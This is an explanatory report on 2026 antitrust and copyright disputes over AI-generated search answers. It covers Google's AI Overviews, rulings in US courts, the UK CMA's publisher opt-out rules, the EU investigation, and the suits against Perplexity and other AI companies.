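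The judge wrote that "the court does not treat Plaintiffs' alleged harms lightly" and mentioned the consequences for journalists and educators whose content Google "takes and repurposes without compensation". But he said that antitrust law can't replace lawmakers' power to deal with economic harm that innovation may cause. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, points out that he did not say Congress should act. His remarks have no legal force, but publishers can quote them when they lobby, and Kint did so immediately.

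### The newspaper case he had dismissed in March

Chegg and Penske had reason to worry before September, because Mehta had dismissed a suit by two other publishers on March 20, 2026. The Helena World Chronicle, a small Arkansas publisher, and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi had sued on behalf of American online news publishers in general. Their complaint covered much more than overviews. For example, the Chronicle had published police body-camera footage that it got through a public records request, and it said Google sent searchers to a copy on YouTube instead of to the Chronicle's site.

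Judge Mehta's opinion in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dealt mainly with standing and market power. To have standing, a private antitrust plaintiff must have been injured in the market where competition was restricted. The newspapers said they supplied content to the search market, but Mehta answered that their losses, such as lost profits and licensing fees, occurred in the news business.

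The rule is like one for a farmer who sells wheat to several bakeries. If one bakery illegally drives out the others, the owners of those bakeries and people who buy bread can usually sue, but the farmer usually can't, even if wheat sales fall. The farmer can sue if the bakeries conspire to hold down the price of wheat, because the injury is then in the wheat market itself. Penske's suit was closer to this exception than the newspapers' was, since Penske alleged that Google was underpaying in the markets for content.

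The newspapers also said that they were Google's customers, buying visits with their articles. Mehta objected that visits could not be both what they bought and what they received for their content. That seems wrong as a general point, since someone who trades apples for pears has both bought pears and received pears for the apples. His second objection was stronger. The newspapers had described no agreement to swap anything, and had only put their pages online "in the hope that Google users will navigate there".

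On market power, the newspapers claimed that Google had 66% of the online news market. They had counted all 767.8 billion visits to Google and YouTube over a year as visits for news. Mehta called this "utterly fanciful", because people also go to YouTube for old music videos and to Google to find Amazon. The newspapers replied that Google's lead was so large that it would dominate anyway.

The newspapers' own figures don't support that reply. Google and YouTube made up 66% of the visits on their list, and all the other sites made up 34%. If those other visits were all for news, Google and YouTube would reach half the market only if about 52% of their visits were for news (0.52 × 66 = 34). Some of the other visits were to sites like Reddit and Facebook, so the threshold is lower, but the newspapers gave no estimate of how many people came to Google for news. They had also conceded that it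 is relatively easy to start an online news site, which makes a monopoly harder to sustain.

Mehta rejected Chegg and Penske's tying claim partly because Google's AI overviews are a feature of search. The legal test is whether enough people want the two products separately. He reasoned that if overviews were a separate product, every other kind of search result might be too. ChatGPT's popularity suggests that many people want AI answers apart from search. Mehta allowed for this by noting that Gemini, Google's chatbot, may well be a separate product. But publishers don't buy Gemini from Google either, so the claim would still have failed.

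In Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*, Lim, a law professor, called the March decision a setback for Penske but not a decisive defeat, because it rested on flaws in how the newspapers had written their complaint. His view was reasonable, since Penske had defined its markets more carefully and did not need the 66% figure. But Penske's main theory required an agreement, and Mehta had already said in March that letting Google crawl a site did not create one.

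### Whether there can be a bargain without bargaining

The best defense of Mehta's reasoning is that Google doesn't promise to crawl a page, list it, rank it well or send anyone to it. A site can lose most of its visitors overnight after a ranking change, and nobody would say that Google had broken a contract. If the court had found an agreement, it would also have had to decide how many visits Google owed and for which pages. Almost every site could then have made the same claim.

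A publisher that relies on search traffic is in a similar position to a café owner beside a railway station. The owner expects passengers to come in, and may have signed a long lease because of it. If the railway then opens its own café on the platform, the owner loses business but can't sue over a broken promise, because the railway made none. The comparison is incomplete because an answer engine uses publishers' own work to produce its answers, while the railway takes nothing from the café to make its coffee.

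The publishers' best reply is that negotiation is a poor test of whether a powerful company has imposed terms. People accept a phone company's standard contract without negotiating, and courts still enforce it. Tying law also covers buyers who were forced to take a product they didn't want, so a lack of free choice doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. If courts look for evidence of negotiation, a company with enough power to refuse all negotiation will be the hardest to sue.

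Google has also talked about an exchange when it suited the company. Reid's 2025 post defended Google's "value exchange" with the web a few months before the company scoffed in court at the idea of an unwritten bargain. Both statements can be honest, since two parties can benefit each other without promising anything. But Reid's post makes it harder to argue that publishers invented their expectations.

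The newspapers' complaint includes one written agreement. The newspapers alleged that Google requires publishers who want to use tools such as Search Console to grant it a permanent, royalty-free license to the content they submit. This is a standard contract that no small publisher could negotiate. As described, it covers content submitted through the tools and has no terms about sending visitors to publishers in return.

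The lack of negotiation therefore shows that Google can set the terms alone, not that there are no terms. Mehta's point about commitments is harder to answer, because even a phone company's standard contract obliges it to provide a phone line. Publishers might have done better to say that Google provides a listing rather than visits, since Google does list pages and needs to crawl them to do so.

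However, Google can list a page without using it for AI. "How a general search engine works" explains why Google must copy a page to show a link to it, but not why it must also be free to write an answer from the page. Google considered separating the two uses in 2024 and has since tested a switch in Britain that separates them, so making AI use a condition of listing was a business choice. Google could reply that it made this choice alone, which would support Mehta's view that there was no agreement.

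### Whether Google's rivals were harmed

To win, the publishers would have had to show harm to competition as well as an agreement. In a footnote to his March opinion, Mehta wrote that Google's demand for news content may not hurt its rivals, because Bing and DuckDuckGo can get the same content "just as Google does". Reciprocal dealing mainly worries antitrust lawyers when it cuts rivals off from supplies.

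That footnote understates how much less publishers lose by refusing Google's rivals than by refusing Google. Emmerich's complaint put DuckDuckGo, Google's nearest competitor as a source of search visits, at 0.17%, so Emmerich would lose very little by blocking it. Publishers also lose little by blocking OpenAI's crawler, and many of them have blocked AI companies. OpenAI can then pay for a license or do without the pages. Google can use them anyway, because few publishers can give up the traffic they would lose by blocking it. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT testified in the remedies case that Google's leverage over the web comes from the traffic it sends.

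This is probably the publishers' strongest theory, since it would mean that Google's conduct harms its competitors as well as its suppliers. It also fits Section 2, which doesn't require an agreement. But getting supplies cheaply violates antitrust law only if the company does it through exclusionary conduct. Publishers would also have to show that Google's saving held back other answer engines, which ChatGPT's growth makes difficult. Google can also point out that its AI rivals trained on a great deal of web content without paying for it.

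If the publishers had won on this theory, the remedy might have changed little for searchers. A right to opt out would help a publisher whose content Google can't replace, such as a newspaper with an exclusive story. But if the gardening site opted out, Google might answer the lawn question from another site's page. The gardening site would then lose its citation, and the overview would still appear above its link. Publishers would gain more if many opted out together, or if Google had to pay for what it used.

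### Appeals and other routes

Neither Chegg nor Penske appears to have announced an appeal or a new complaint by early December 2026. Private parties usually have 30 days to appeal after a final judgment, so a notice may have been due by October 30. Such notices are short and often attract no coverage, so either company may have filed one without it being reported. On appeal, the companies could argue that Mehta demanded too much evidence of an agreement before they had seen any of Google's internal documents.

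The government's search case is also on appeal, with both sides challenging parts of Mehta's decisions. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), dated October 21, was marked as awaiting a date for argument. Both sides had asked for one as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Publishers would lose the finding on which they based their suits if the appeals court overturned the 2024 ruling, and even if it upheld the ruling, they would still have to solve the problems that Mehta found in September.

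Mehta did not decide whether overviews infringe copyright, a separate question from whether they harm competition. His ruling does not bind regulators abroad, and European law on abuse of dominance can cover unfair terms that a company imposes without an agreement.

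## British and European action on Google's use of publisher content

The American suits failed mainly because Chegg and Penske could not show that Google had agreed to anything. British and EU regulators don't have to show an agreement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has written rules for Google without finding that it broke any law. Those rules let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers without losing their place in ordinary results. The European Commission is investigating whether Google has abused a dominant position, which a company can do alone. The British right to opt out is a gain for publishers, but a publisher that uses it may lose visits, because the AI Overview will usually appear anyway.

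### How the CMA can set rules without finding a breach

A 2024 law lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The CMA noted in a press release that the status doesn't imply anti-competitive conduct. Similarly, a water company has to follow service rules because its customers can't easily go elsewhere, whether or not it has mistreated them.

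Once the CMA has designated a company, it can write conduct requirements for that company alone. Each requirement must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and must belong to a type that the law lists. The CMA also has to consult the public and show that the burden is proportionate to the aim. It designated Google in general search on October 10, 2025, proposed rules on publishers' content on January 28, 2026, and imposed them on June 3. The process took less than eight months from designation, while Chegg's suit lasted more than eighteen months without getting past its first stage.

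The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a gardening site has the same rights as the BBC. The requirement covers AI answers shown to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. A site in Ohio can therefore withhold its pages from those answers, and Google may not retaliate by lowering the site's rank in other countries.

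The requirement has three parts. Publishers and their trade bodies asked for more on each of them:

| Part | What Google must do | What the CMA declined to require |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Let publishers withhold content from AI answers and from model training | Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode; asking publishers' consent first |
| Transparency | Explain how it uses content; report how often AI features show a publisher's links and how often people click them | Separate figures for each feature; a record of what Google crawls and why |
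| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them | A minimum standard of prominence; a complaints process |

### What a publisher can now refuse

The controls cover grounding, training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job, such as writing overviews). The January proposal did not cover fine-tuning of the models in Search. Publishers objected that if they refused grounding, Google could fine-tune a model on the same pages instead. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost visits, and that without the pages its models might get worse at judging how relevant those pages were. In later talks, Google confirmed that it could keep withheld pages out of fine-tuning for the models that only write AI answers. The CMA then added fine-tuning to the rule. Google doesn't have to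 remove anything a model has already learned.

A publisher that wants to refuse all grounding and training has to use two settings. Google's new switch covers grounding in Search, and the older Google-Extended setting covers training as well as grounding in products outside Search, such as the Gemini app.

The CMA also insisted that publishers be able to withhold a single page or a directory (a section of a site). The gardening site could then keep its herbicide tests out of overviews while leaving in its planting calendar, which Google could easily replace. Google objected that page-level control would require constant recrawling and give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling, and Google already obeys other page-level instructions, such as nosnippet. These points seem to answer at least the objection about recrawling.

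Under the decision, Google has nine months, until March 3, 2027, to introduce page-level control of grounding. The other changes took effect after six months, on December 3, 2026, although the press release gives Google nine months for all of them.

Google may not use a publisher's decision to opt out as a ranking signal, or display the site's links differently because of it, anywhere in Search outside the AI features. Without this rule, opting out would make a site's ordinary link less attractive, as nosnippet does.

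However, a site can keep its rank and still lose visits. In the randomized experiment, the first ordinary result received about half as many clicks when an overview appeared above it. The rule does not cover this loss, since the link is still first. The rule also depends on which parts of the page count as AI features, and Google has been changing that. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that Google is putting carousels of news stories inside overviews. A newspaper that opts out may therefore lose a kind of placement that used to be part of ordinary search.

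The training controls also have a gap. Google is not allowed to get around a publisher's refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the withheld pages. Publishers pointed out that the legality of some of these datasets is in dispute. The CMA replied that anyone can use them, so they give Google no special advantage. The gap probably matters more for training than for grounding, because old datasets don't contain recent news.

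### What Google must tell publishers and users

Google has to report impressions (how often a publisher's content appears), clicks and click-through rates for its AI features separately from the rest of Search. Many publishers also wanted separate figures for each of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said people move between the two so freely that separate counts would be volatile and misleading, and the CMA did not require them.

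Google must also tell publishers whether each visit came from an AI feature, which may be the more useful requirement. Publishers can then check for themselves whether those readers stay, subscribe or buy. The CMA preferred this to asking Google for its own measure of click quality, which publishers would have had little reason to trust.

The label can overstate how many visits come from Google's AI features. Google adds it to the web address that British users open from an AI feature, and Southern (2026), in *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*, reports that it stays there when people share the link. If a reader sends the address to ten friends, the site may count eleven visits from Google's AI. Publishers can correct for this by also checking which site each visitor came from.

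The CMA weakened its attribution proposal in two places. It had suggested that Google credit any content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but dropped the phrase because nobody could reliably identify which pages had done so. It had also asked for figures on factual accuracy, but dropped that request because rivals would not have to publish theirs and it had no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google still has to explain what it does to measure and improve accuracy.

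The remaining duty is fairly weak, since the "reasonable steps" may take account of design and user experience. It should help readers who want to check a claim, but it won't restore much traffic because few people click citations.

### Why the CMA rejected separate crawlers and left out payment

Many publishers instead wanted Google to be required to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then allow the search crawler and block the AI one, as it can block OpenAI's, without having to trust Google to respect a setting.

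The CMA considered requiring a second crawler about as effective as better controls but more expensive. Googlebot accounts for roughly half of all web crawling, according to an industry estimate that the CMA cites, and a second crawler of that size would slightly raise costs for a vast number of sites. Google called the idea an extreme structural remedy, and Microsoft, which runs the rival search engine Bing, also thought it disproportionate. Supporters replied that Google already runs several crawlers, though the CMA found that the others are far smaller than Googlebot.

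Its better argument is that even if publishers blocked an AI crawler, Google would still have the copy its search crawler made, and someone would still have to check that Google didn't write answers from it. The argument about cost is weaker because it relies partly on Google's own estimates. The decision also has a drawback for publishers, since a second crawler would have shown them how often Google fetched their pages for AI.

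For now, much of the checking depends on Google's own reports. Google has to file them every six months in the first year, with data on how many publishers use each control. Several publishers had asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided it could order one later if it had concerns.

Some publishers also asked the CMA to set fair terms, including payment. They argued that overviews had become so prominent that few sites could realistically leave them, so a right to leave would not make Google negotiate. The CMA disagreed for now. It expects the controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, and says it will "bring forward work on further measures" if they don't. It also declined to replace the opt-out with a requirement that Google get permission first. It considered the controls effective enough for its aim and independent of the government's work on AI and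 copyright.

### The fair ranking rule

Two weeks later, on June 17, the CMA also required Google to rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" and give businesses more information about how ranking works, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes* that the rule also covers AI Overviews.

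Google must also give notice of significant ranking changes, which should help publishers distinguish the effects of those changes from the effects of overviews. But a fair-ranking rule mainly helps sites that Google has ranked too low, and does little for a top-ranked site when users have little reason to click because an answer appears above it.

### Google's switch and who has used it

Google announced its opt-out switch on the day of the CMA's decision. The switch is a setting in Search Console, a free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform on Google. A site that opts out gets no impressions or visits from AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. At launch the switch applied only to whole domains, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google made it available worldwide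 on August 31.

Few publishers seem to have used Google's AI opt-out by the autumn. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site *Trusted Reviews*, said "everyone is holding off" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). Google was showing publishers their impressions in AI features but not their clicks, so they could not tell how much traffic they would lose by opting out. The Economist Group had not tested the opt-out either. The *Daily Mail* was also cautious, even though its owner had complained to the CMA of severe losses from overviews. Carly Steven, an editorial director at the paper, said it still matters to be where users are.

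Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* made the same complaint in June about what it called a drip-feed of data. Google has since extended its click data to publishers worldwide, just before the British deadline, according to Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026). This weakens the complaint, but the timing is awkward because many publishers don't want to experiment with their traffic during the Christmas shopping season.

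One site that opted out estimated that AI Overviews and AI Mode had been sending it 21% of its clicks, and its ordinary listings may have done better afterward (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). A single site's traffic changes for many reasons, so neither result is strong evidence about other sites. But if the 21% is roughly right, clicks from the ordinary listings would have to rise by more than a quarter (21 ÷ 79) to make up for the loss.

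Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. This presumably affects only publishers that sign. Google has been testing payments to some publishers, and it would make sense for it to ask them to give up the opt-out in return.

### Why leaving alone rarely pays

Publishers would have reason to hesitate even with perfect data. Suppose people search 1,000 times for how to fix a weedy lawn, five equally good gardening sites get all the visits, and the overview cites all five. At the rates in the experiment's April draft, people would make about 380 outside clicks, 30 through the overview's citations and 350 through ordinary links. Each site would get 76 visits, 6 from citations and 70 from ordinary links. Without an overview, people would make 610 clicks and each site would get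 122 visits.

Now suppose one site withdraws. Google writes much the same overview from the other four, so searchers behave as before. The site keeps its 70 visits from ordinary links but loses the 6 from citations, which the other four share. Even if all six of those readers clicked its ordinary link instead, it would only break even.

| Who withdraws | Does the overview appear? | Visits to each site that withdraws | Visits to each site that stays |
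|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | – | 76 |
| One site | Yes, from four sites | 70 | 78 |
| Four sites | Yes, from one site | 70 | 100 |
| All five sites | No | 122 | – |
| One site that Google can't replace | No | 122 | 122 |

All five sites would be better off if they all left, but the first to leave would lose visits. Once the other four had left, the last would gain by following, because it would get 122 visits instead of 100. So five sites that trusted one another could leave and stay out, if competition law allowed them to coordinate.

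With more sites, even that fails. If twenty sites shared the same searches and all of them withdrew, each would get 610 ÷ 20 = 30.5 visits. A site that went back alone would bring the overview back and collect every citation click, for a total of 350 ÷ 20 + 30 = 47.5 visits. The next site to return would gain too. On these numbers, a boycott starts to fail at nine sites. This assumes that an overview based on one site would be as good as one based on twenty, which is too pessimistic for some questions, but far more than nine web pages cover lawn weeds.

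The opt-out is effective only in the last row of the table. If only one site has tested the herbicides and Google can't answer without those tests, withdrawing removes the overview and the site gets 122 visits. Its four competitors also get 122 visits each, without opting out. In practice, Google might still publish an overview that leaves out the test results, and the site would get between 70 and 122 visits.

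Most pages soon have substitutes that Google can use. After a newspaper publishes an exclusive story, other outlets report it, and Google can write an overview from their versions. Original data, long interviews and reviews based on testing should be harder to replace. Page-level control will help publishers because they will be able to withhold only the pages that Google can't replace and still be cited for the rest.

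In the example, each of the five sites has good reason to stay in, even though each loses 46 visits to AI Overviews. Low use of the switch therefore doesn't show that publishers are happy with the overviews. The CMA plans to monitor how many publishers use the controls, as a sign of whether publishers can use them in practice. It would learn more by asking those that stay in whether they would leave if their competitors did.

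### What the European Commission suspects

On December 9, 2025, the European Commission opened case AT.40983 into Google's use of online content for AI. It suspects Google of using publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying the publishers appropriately or letting them refuse and still keep their place in Search. It has a similar concern about YouTube, where people who upload videos have to let Google train AI on them, while YouTube's rules stop rival developers from doing the same.

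These suspicions involve two kinds of harm. Google may be imposing unfair terms on the people who supply its content, and it may be giving itself access to material that its AI rivals can't get on the same terms. The second resembles the theory that might have helped American publishers most, because it concerns competitors as well as suppliers.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements between companies, and Article 102 covers abuse by a dominant company. The Commission is using Article 102, so it doesn't need to show that Google and publishers made an agreement. Article 102 also goes further than the American rule against monopolization, because it can forbid a dominant company from exploiting the people who depend on it. It expressly lists imposing "unfair trading conditions" as an example of abuse.

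The Commission still has to show that the terms are unfair. European courts have broadly asked whether a dominant company imposes a condition that harms the other party and goes beyond what its legitimate purpose requires. Google has to copy the gardening site's page to list it, but its new switch makes it hard to argue that it could not list a page without also using it to write answers.

When the case opened, Google said the complaint risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever. It can also point to the switch. If publishers can now refuse AI use and keep their ranking, the condition the Commission objected to is gone, at least formally. That wouldn't excuse Google's conduct in the years before the switch existed, and a publisher that stays in still isn't paid for its content unless it has a separate deal.

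### How far the Google Shopping case reaches

The leading precedent is about self-preferencing, in which a company uses its control of one service to favor another of its own. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google displayed that service in a prominent box with pictures, while its ranking rules pushed rival comparison sites down. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024.

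Google had argued that it had to give rivals a place in its box only if they could not do business without one. This is the strict test that applies when a company refuses to supply a competitor. The court held that the test didn't apply, because Google already included the rivals in its results but treated them worse than itself. An American court might have been more receptive to Google's argument. The ruling means publishers could complain about how Google treats them within Search without first proving that it had to list them.

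AI Overviews resemble the shopping service in that Google's own answer usually appears at the top, in a format no publisher can use, and never has to compete for that position. But the court said that a dominant company doesn't break the law every time it favors its own product. The shopping service was also a separate business with obvious rivals, whereas Google can argue that an overview is simply a better results page. Mehta accepted something close to that argument when he treated overviews as a feature of search.

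A remedy would also be harder to design than it was after the shopping decision, when Google let rival comparison services bid for places in its box. The gardening site wants people to read its page and has no summary of the whole web to put in the same space, so it isn't clear what equal treatment would mean for it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has since directly banned the largest platforms from favoring their own services, and the Commission doesn't have to prove harm to competition to enforce the ban. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), dated July 23, found that Google Search favors the company's own services in its rankings, including those for comparing products and for finding flights, trains and places to stay. That finding fits a hotel-booking site's situation much better than a newspaper's. Publishers could use the same rule if they persuaded the Commission that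 an overview is a distinct service competing with theirs.

### The case in late 2026

In July, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire to find out whether Google's opt-out solves the problem, with replies due by August 28. It asked whether they would use the opt-out, what their decision depended on, and about Google's plan, announced in May, to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in one AI search. The publishers' answers could determine the outcome, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

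Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, argues that a right to refuse gives publishers little control if they can't use it without losing traffic. The case of the five gardening sites supports that view for most publishers, though not for those with content that Google can't replace. If the Commission only counted how many publishers had opted out, it could wrongly assume that the rest had consented, when they may have feared losing traffic. The Commission was therefore right to ask for their reasons, although publishers know that their answers may affect whether Google has to pay them.

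More evidence has come from France, where Google launched AI Overviews only on July 22, 2026. In August, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five French publisher groups submitted evidence from the launch to the Commission (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Because the launch came late, French sites can be compared before and after it, and with sites in countries where nothing changed that month. But three months is a short time, and the groups that submitted the evidence want Google to lose the case.

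The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. It can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue, order the company to change its terms, or accept binding promises from it. The Commission has no deadline, and the shopping case took more than six years to reach a fine and another seven to get through the courts.

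## Licences, payments and copyright suits over AI answers

A publisher that can't make Google pay through antitrust law can sue for copyright infringement or try to sell a licence. Perplexity, whose main product is an answer engine, shares revenue with some publishers while others sue it. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether an answer engine may write its answers from news articles without permission, so the two sides are negotiating prices without knowing whether the law requires payment.

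### What Perplexity pays publishers

Perplexity pays publishers through two programs. Its Publishers Program shares revenue with some publishers but not with CNN, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026). The other program, Comet Plus, is a $5 monthly subscription that passes 80% of the fee to participating outlets, according to AllMind AI's *The New York Times is suing Perplexity for copyright infringement*. When Perplexity launched Comet Plus in 2025, it said it would divide the money based on how often people visited a publisher's pages, answers cited them, and its AI agent used them.

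Publishers share four dollars a month for each Comet Plus subscriber, which is generous for this market. If a subscriber asks 200 questions a month, publishers as a group get 2 cents per question, roughly what a site funded by advertising earns from a visit. But Perplexity users who don't subscribe to Comet Plus add nothing, and publishers have to rely on Perplexity's count of how often it used their work.

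The programs have also become evidence in court. CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* all argue that Perplexity pays some publishers and takes the same kind of material from the rest. Paying one publisher makes it harder to argue that nobody would buy a licence for such material. It isn't an admission that the law requires payment, because a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get cleaner data.

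### The suits against Perplexity

All six of these suits are in federal court in Manhattan:

| Plaintiff | Sued in | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the *New York Post* | October 2024 | Deadline for expert evidence passed on October 19; no reported fair-use ruling |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | September 2025 | Perplexity has asked the judge to dismiss the claim over its answers; no reported ruling |
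| Reddit | Fall 2025 | Most of the suit can go ahead |
| *New York Times* | December 2025 | Perplexity has asked the judge to dismiss parts of the suit; no reported ruling |
| *Chicago Tribune* | December 2025 | The same |
| CNN | May 2026 | The same |

The news and reference publishers object to Perplexity copying whole pages into the index it searches, and to its answers, which allegedly repeat or closely track their wording. CNN alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items. Several of the publishers add a trademark claim, because Perplexity has sometimes attributed invented facts to them. In its own case, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a data company, of scraping Reddit content to sell to Perplexity. A judge largely refused to dismiss that case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

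The Dow Jones case is the furthest along of the publishers' suits, so Judge Katherine Polk Failla could be the first to rule on fair use in a case against Perplexity. In August 2025 she refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. She also set the October deadline, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits.

The *Times* also says Perplexity kept fetching its articles after the newspaper had blocked the company's crawler and asked it to stop. The block may matter more than the request, because Judge Sidney Stein ruled in December 2025, in the separate litigation against OpenAI, that ignoring a robots.txt file does not violate the federal law against getting around technical locks (Sookman, 2025). A robots.txt file is only a request to stay away, while a block stops crawlers unless they find a way past it.

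### How Perplexity defends itself

Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesperson, responded to CNN's suit by saying, "You can't copyright facts." In the Dow Jones case, the company said that courts have long allowed search engines to copy pages into a searchable database. Both statements are broadly right about the law, but the parties dispute whether they describe what Perplexity does.

Perplexity also argues that infringing answers result from "atypical usage" and that the user who extracts the text is the one who copies it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). That defense is reasonable if a user pastes in the address of a paywalled article and asks for the full text, but weak if the user asks what happened in Congress today, because Perplexity then chooses the articles, copies them and writes the answer. The *Times* and the *Tribune*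 made much the same reply in May 2026, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

Perplexity also objects that the two papers gave only 11 examples of answers that were too similar, covering six of the 3,240 works they listed, and no supporting facts for the other 3,234. A judge can learn little from these numbers about how often copying happens, because outsiders can't see the answers Perplexity gives other people. If the claims go ahead, the papers can ask for those records.

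### When a summary infringes

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, including the choice of words and, to some extent, the selection and order of material. It doesn't protect the facts, however much they cost to find. The gardening site that paid for herbicide tests therefore can't stop anyone from reporting the results:

| Answer based on the site's review | Likely position in copyright law |
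|---|---|
| One sentence naming the best product and the grass it damages | Reports facts, so no infringement |
| Six paragraphs that follow the review's order, comparisons and reasoning in slightly different words | Open to dispute |
| The reviewer's own paragraphs, word for word | Copies protected expression, so the deployer needs a defense such as fair use |

The most useful ruling on the middle row came in a suit by Advance Local Media and other publishers against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The publishers complained of "substitutive summaries" detailed enough to replace their articles. Cohere replied that its summaries only restated facts. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim because the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries also copied the articles' expression. She did not find that any summary infringed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's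 *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) still listed the case in August 2026.

A few weeks earlier, Stein had let novelists pursue a similar claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's summaries of books such as *A Game of Thrones*. News publishers have a harder case than novelists because reporters don't invent the events they cover. George R. R. Martin invented the events in his novels, so a summary takes something he created even if the wording is new.

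Publishers would gain only limited protection from winning a suit over the wording of answers, because a deployer could train its model to paraphrase more thoroughly. The answers would then be lawful and still replace visits to the source. The claim over copying whole pages into an index doesn't have this weakness, because Perplexity makes those copies however it words its answers. That claim depends mainly on whether the copying is fair use.

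### Whether the answer replaces the article

Fair use allows some copying without permission. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. They generally give most weight to market effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). That factor can decide a case alone. Contreras (2026) summarizes a 2025 ruling in which a judge thought that training AI on books was usually not fair use but still found for Meta, because the authors' lawyers had not made that case.

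The federal appeals court that covers New York has ruled on two databases that resemble an answer engine's index. In 2015, it allowed Google to scan entire books, since searchers saw only short snippets that could not replace a book. In 2018, it ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television and let clients watch clips of up to ten minutes, because Fox News could have charged for that access. An AI answer is usually much more complete than a snippet but shows less of the original than a ten-minute clip.

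If the gardening site sues an answer engine over its herbicide review, it first has to show that readers use the answer instead of the review. The randomized experiment is good evidence that this happens on Google, and Perplexity made this easier to argue by advertising that users could "skip the links". The *Times* complaint also cites a finding by TollBit, a content-licensing company, that AI search engines send about 96% less traffic to news sites and blogs than ordinary search does. TollBit has an interest in that result, but Chartbeat's data also show few visits from chatbots.

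It is harder to connect the lost readers to the copying of protected expression. If people stayed away because one sentence told them which product to buy, they needed only a fact, which anyone may use. If they stayed away because the answer reproduced most of the reviewer's explanation, the loss counts as harm from the copying. Agarwal and Sen write that their results may be relevant to market effects but do not establish that an overview is similar enough to a work to infringe.

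Perplexity can argue that this reasoning also protects its index, since an answer made of facts harms no market that copyright covers. The publishers can reply that Perplexity needed the whole article to produce the answer and could have paid for it. Counting lost license fees is somewhat circular, because a publisher is entitled to a fee only if the use isn't fair. Courts in New York therefore count fees only in markets that exist or are likely to develop. Two California judges refused in 2025 to count lost fees for AI training, but a market for articles used in answers is now easier to show, and each deal that OpenAI or Google signs gives the publishers still in court more evidence of one.

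In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the *Times*' suit against OpenAI. It argues that training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely isn't, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The distinction is sensible because a fetched page supplies the answer to a particular question when the reader might have visited the source, while an article in the training data has a much less direct effect on any one visit. Stein has yet to rule on fair use in the case, which covers more than 10.8 million works.

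### Why the ROSS ruling settles little

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct legal research startup. ROSS had trained a search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, and the court held that this was not fair use. Publishers would like to apply the decision to answer engines, but the case differs from theirs in several ways.

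ROSS's tool found passages in court opinions and did not write anything. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The dispute was about training, whereas the suits against Perplexity are largely about fetching pages and answering from them. ROSS also used Westlaw's material to build a direct competitor, while a newspaper and an answer engine compete for only some of the same readers. The Third Circuit's decisions don't bind judges in New York, where the Perplexity, Cohere and OpenAI cases are.

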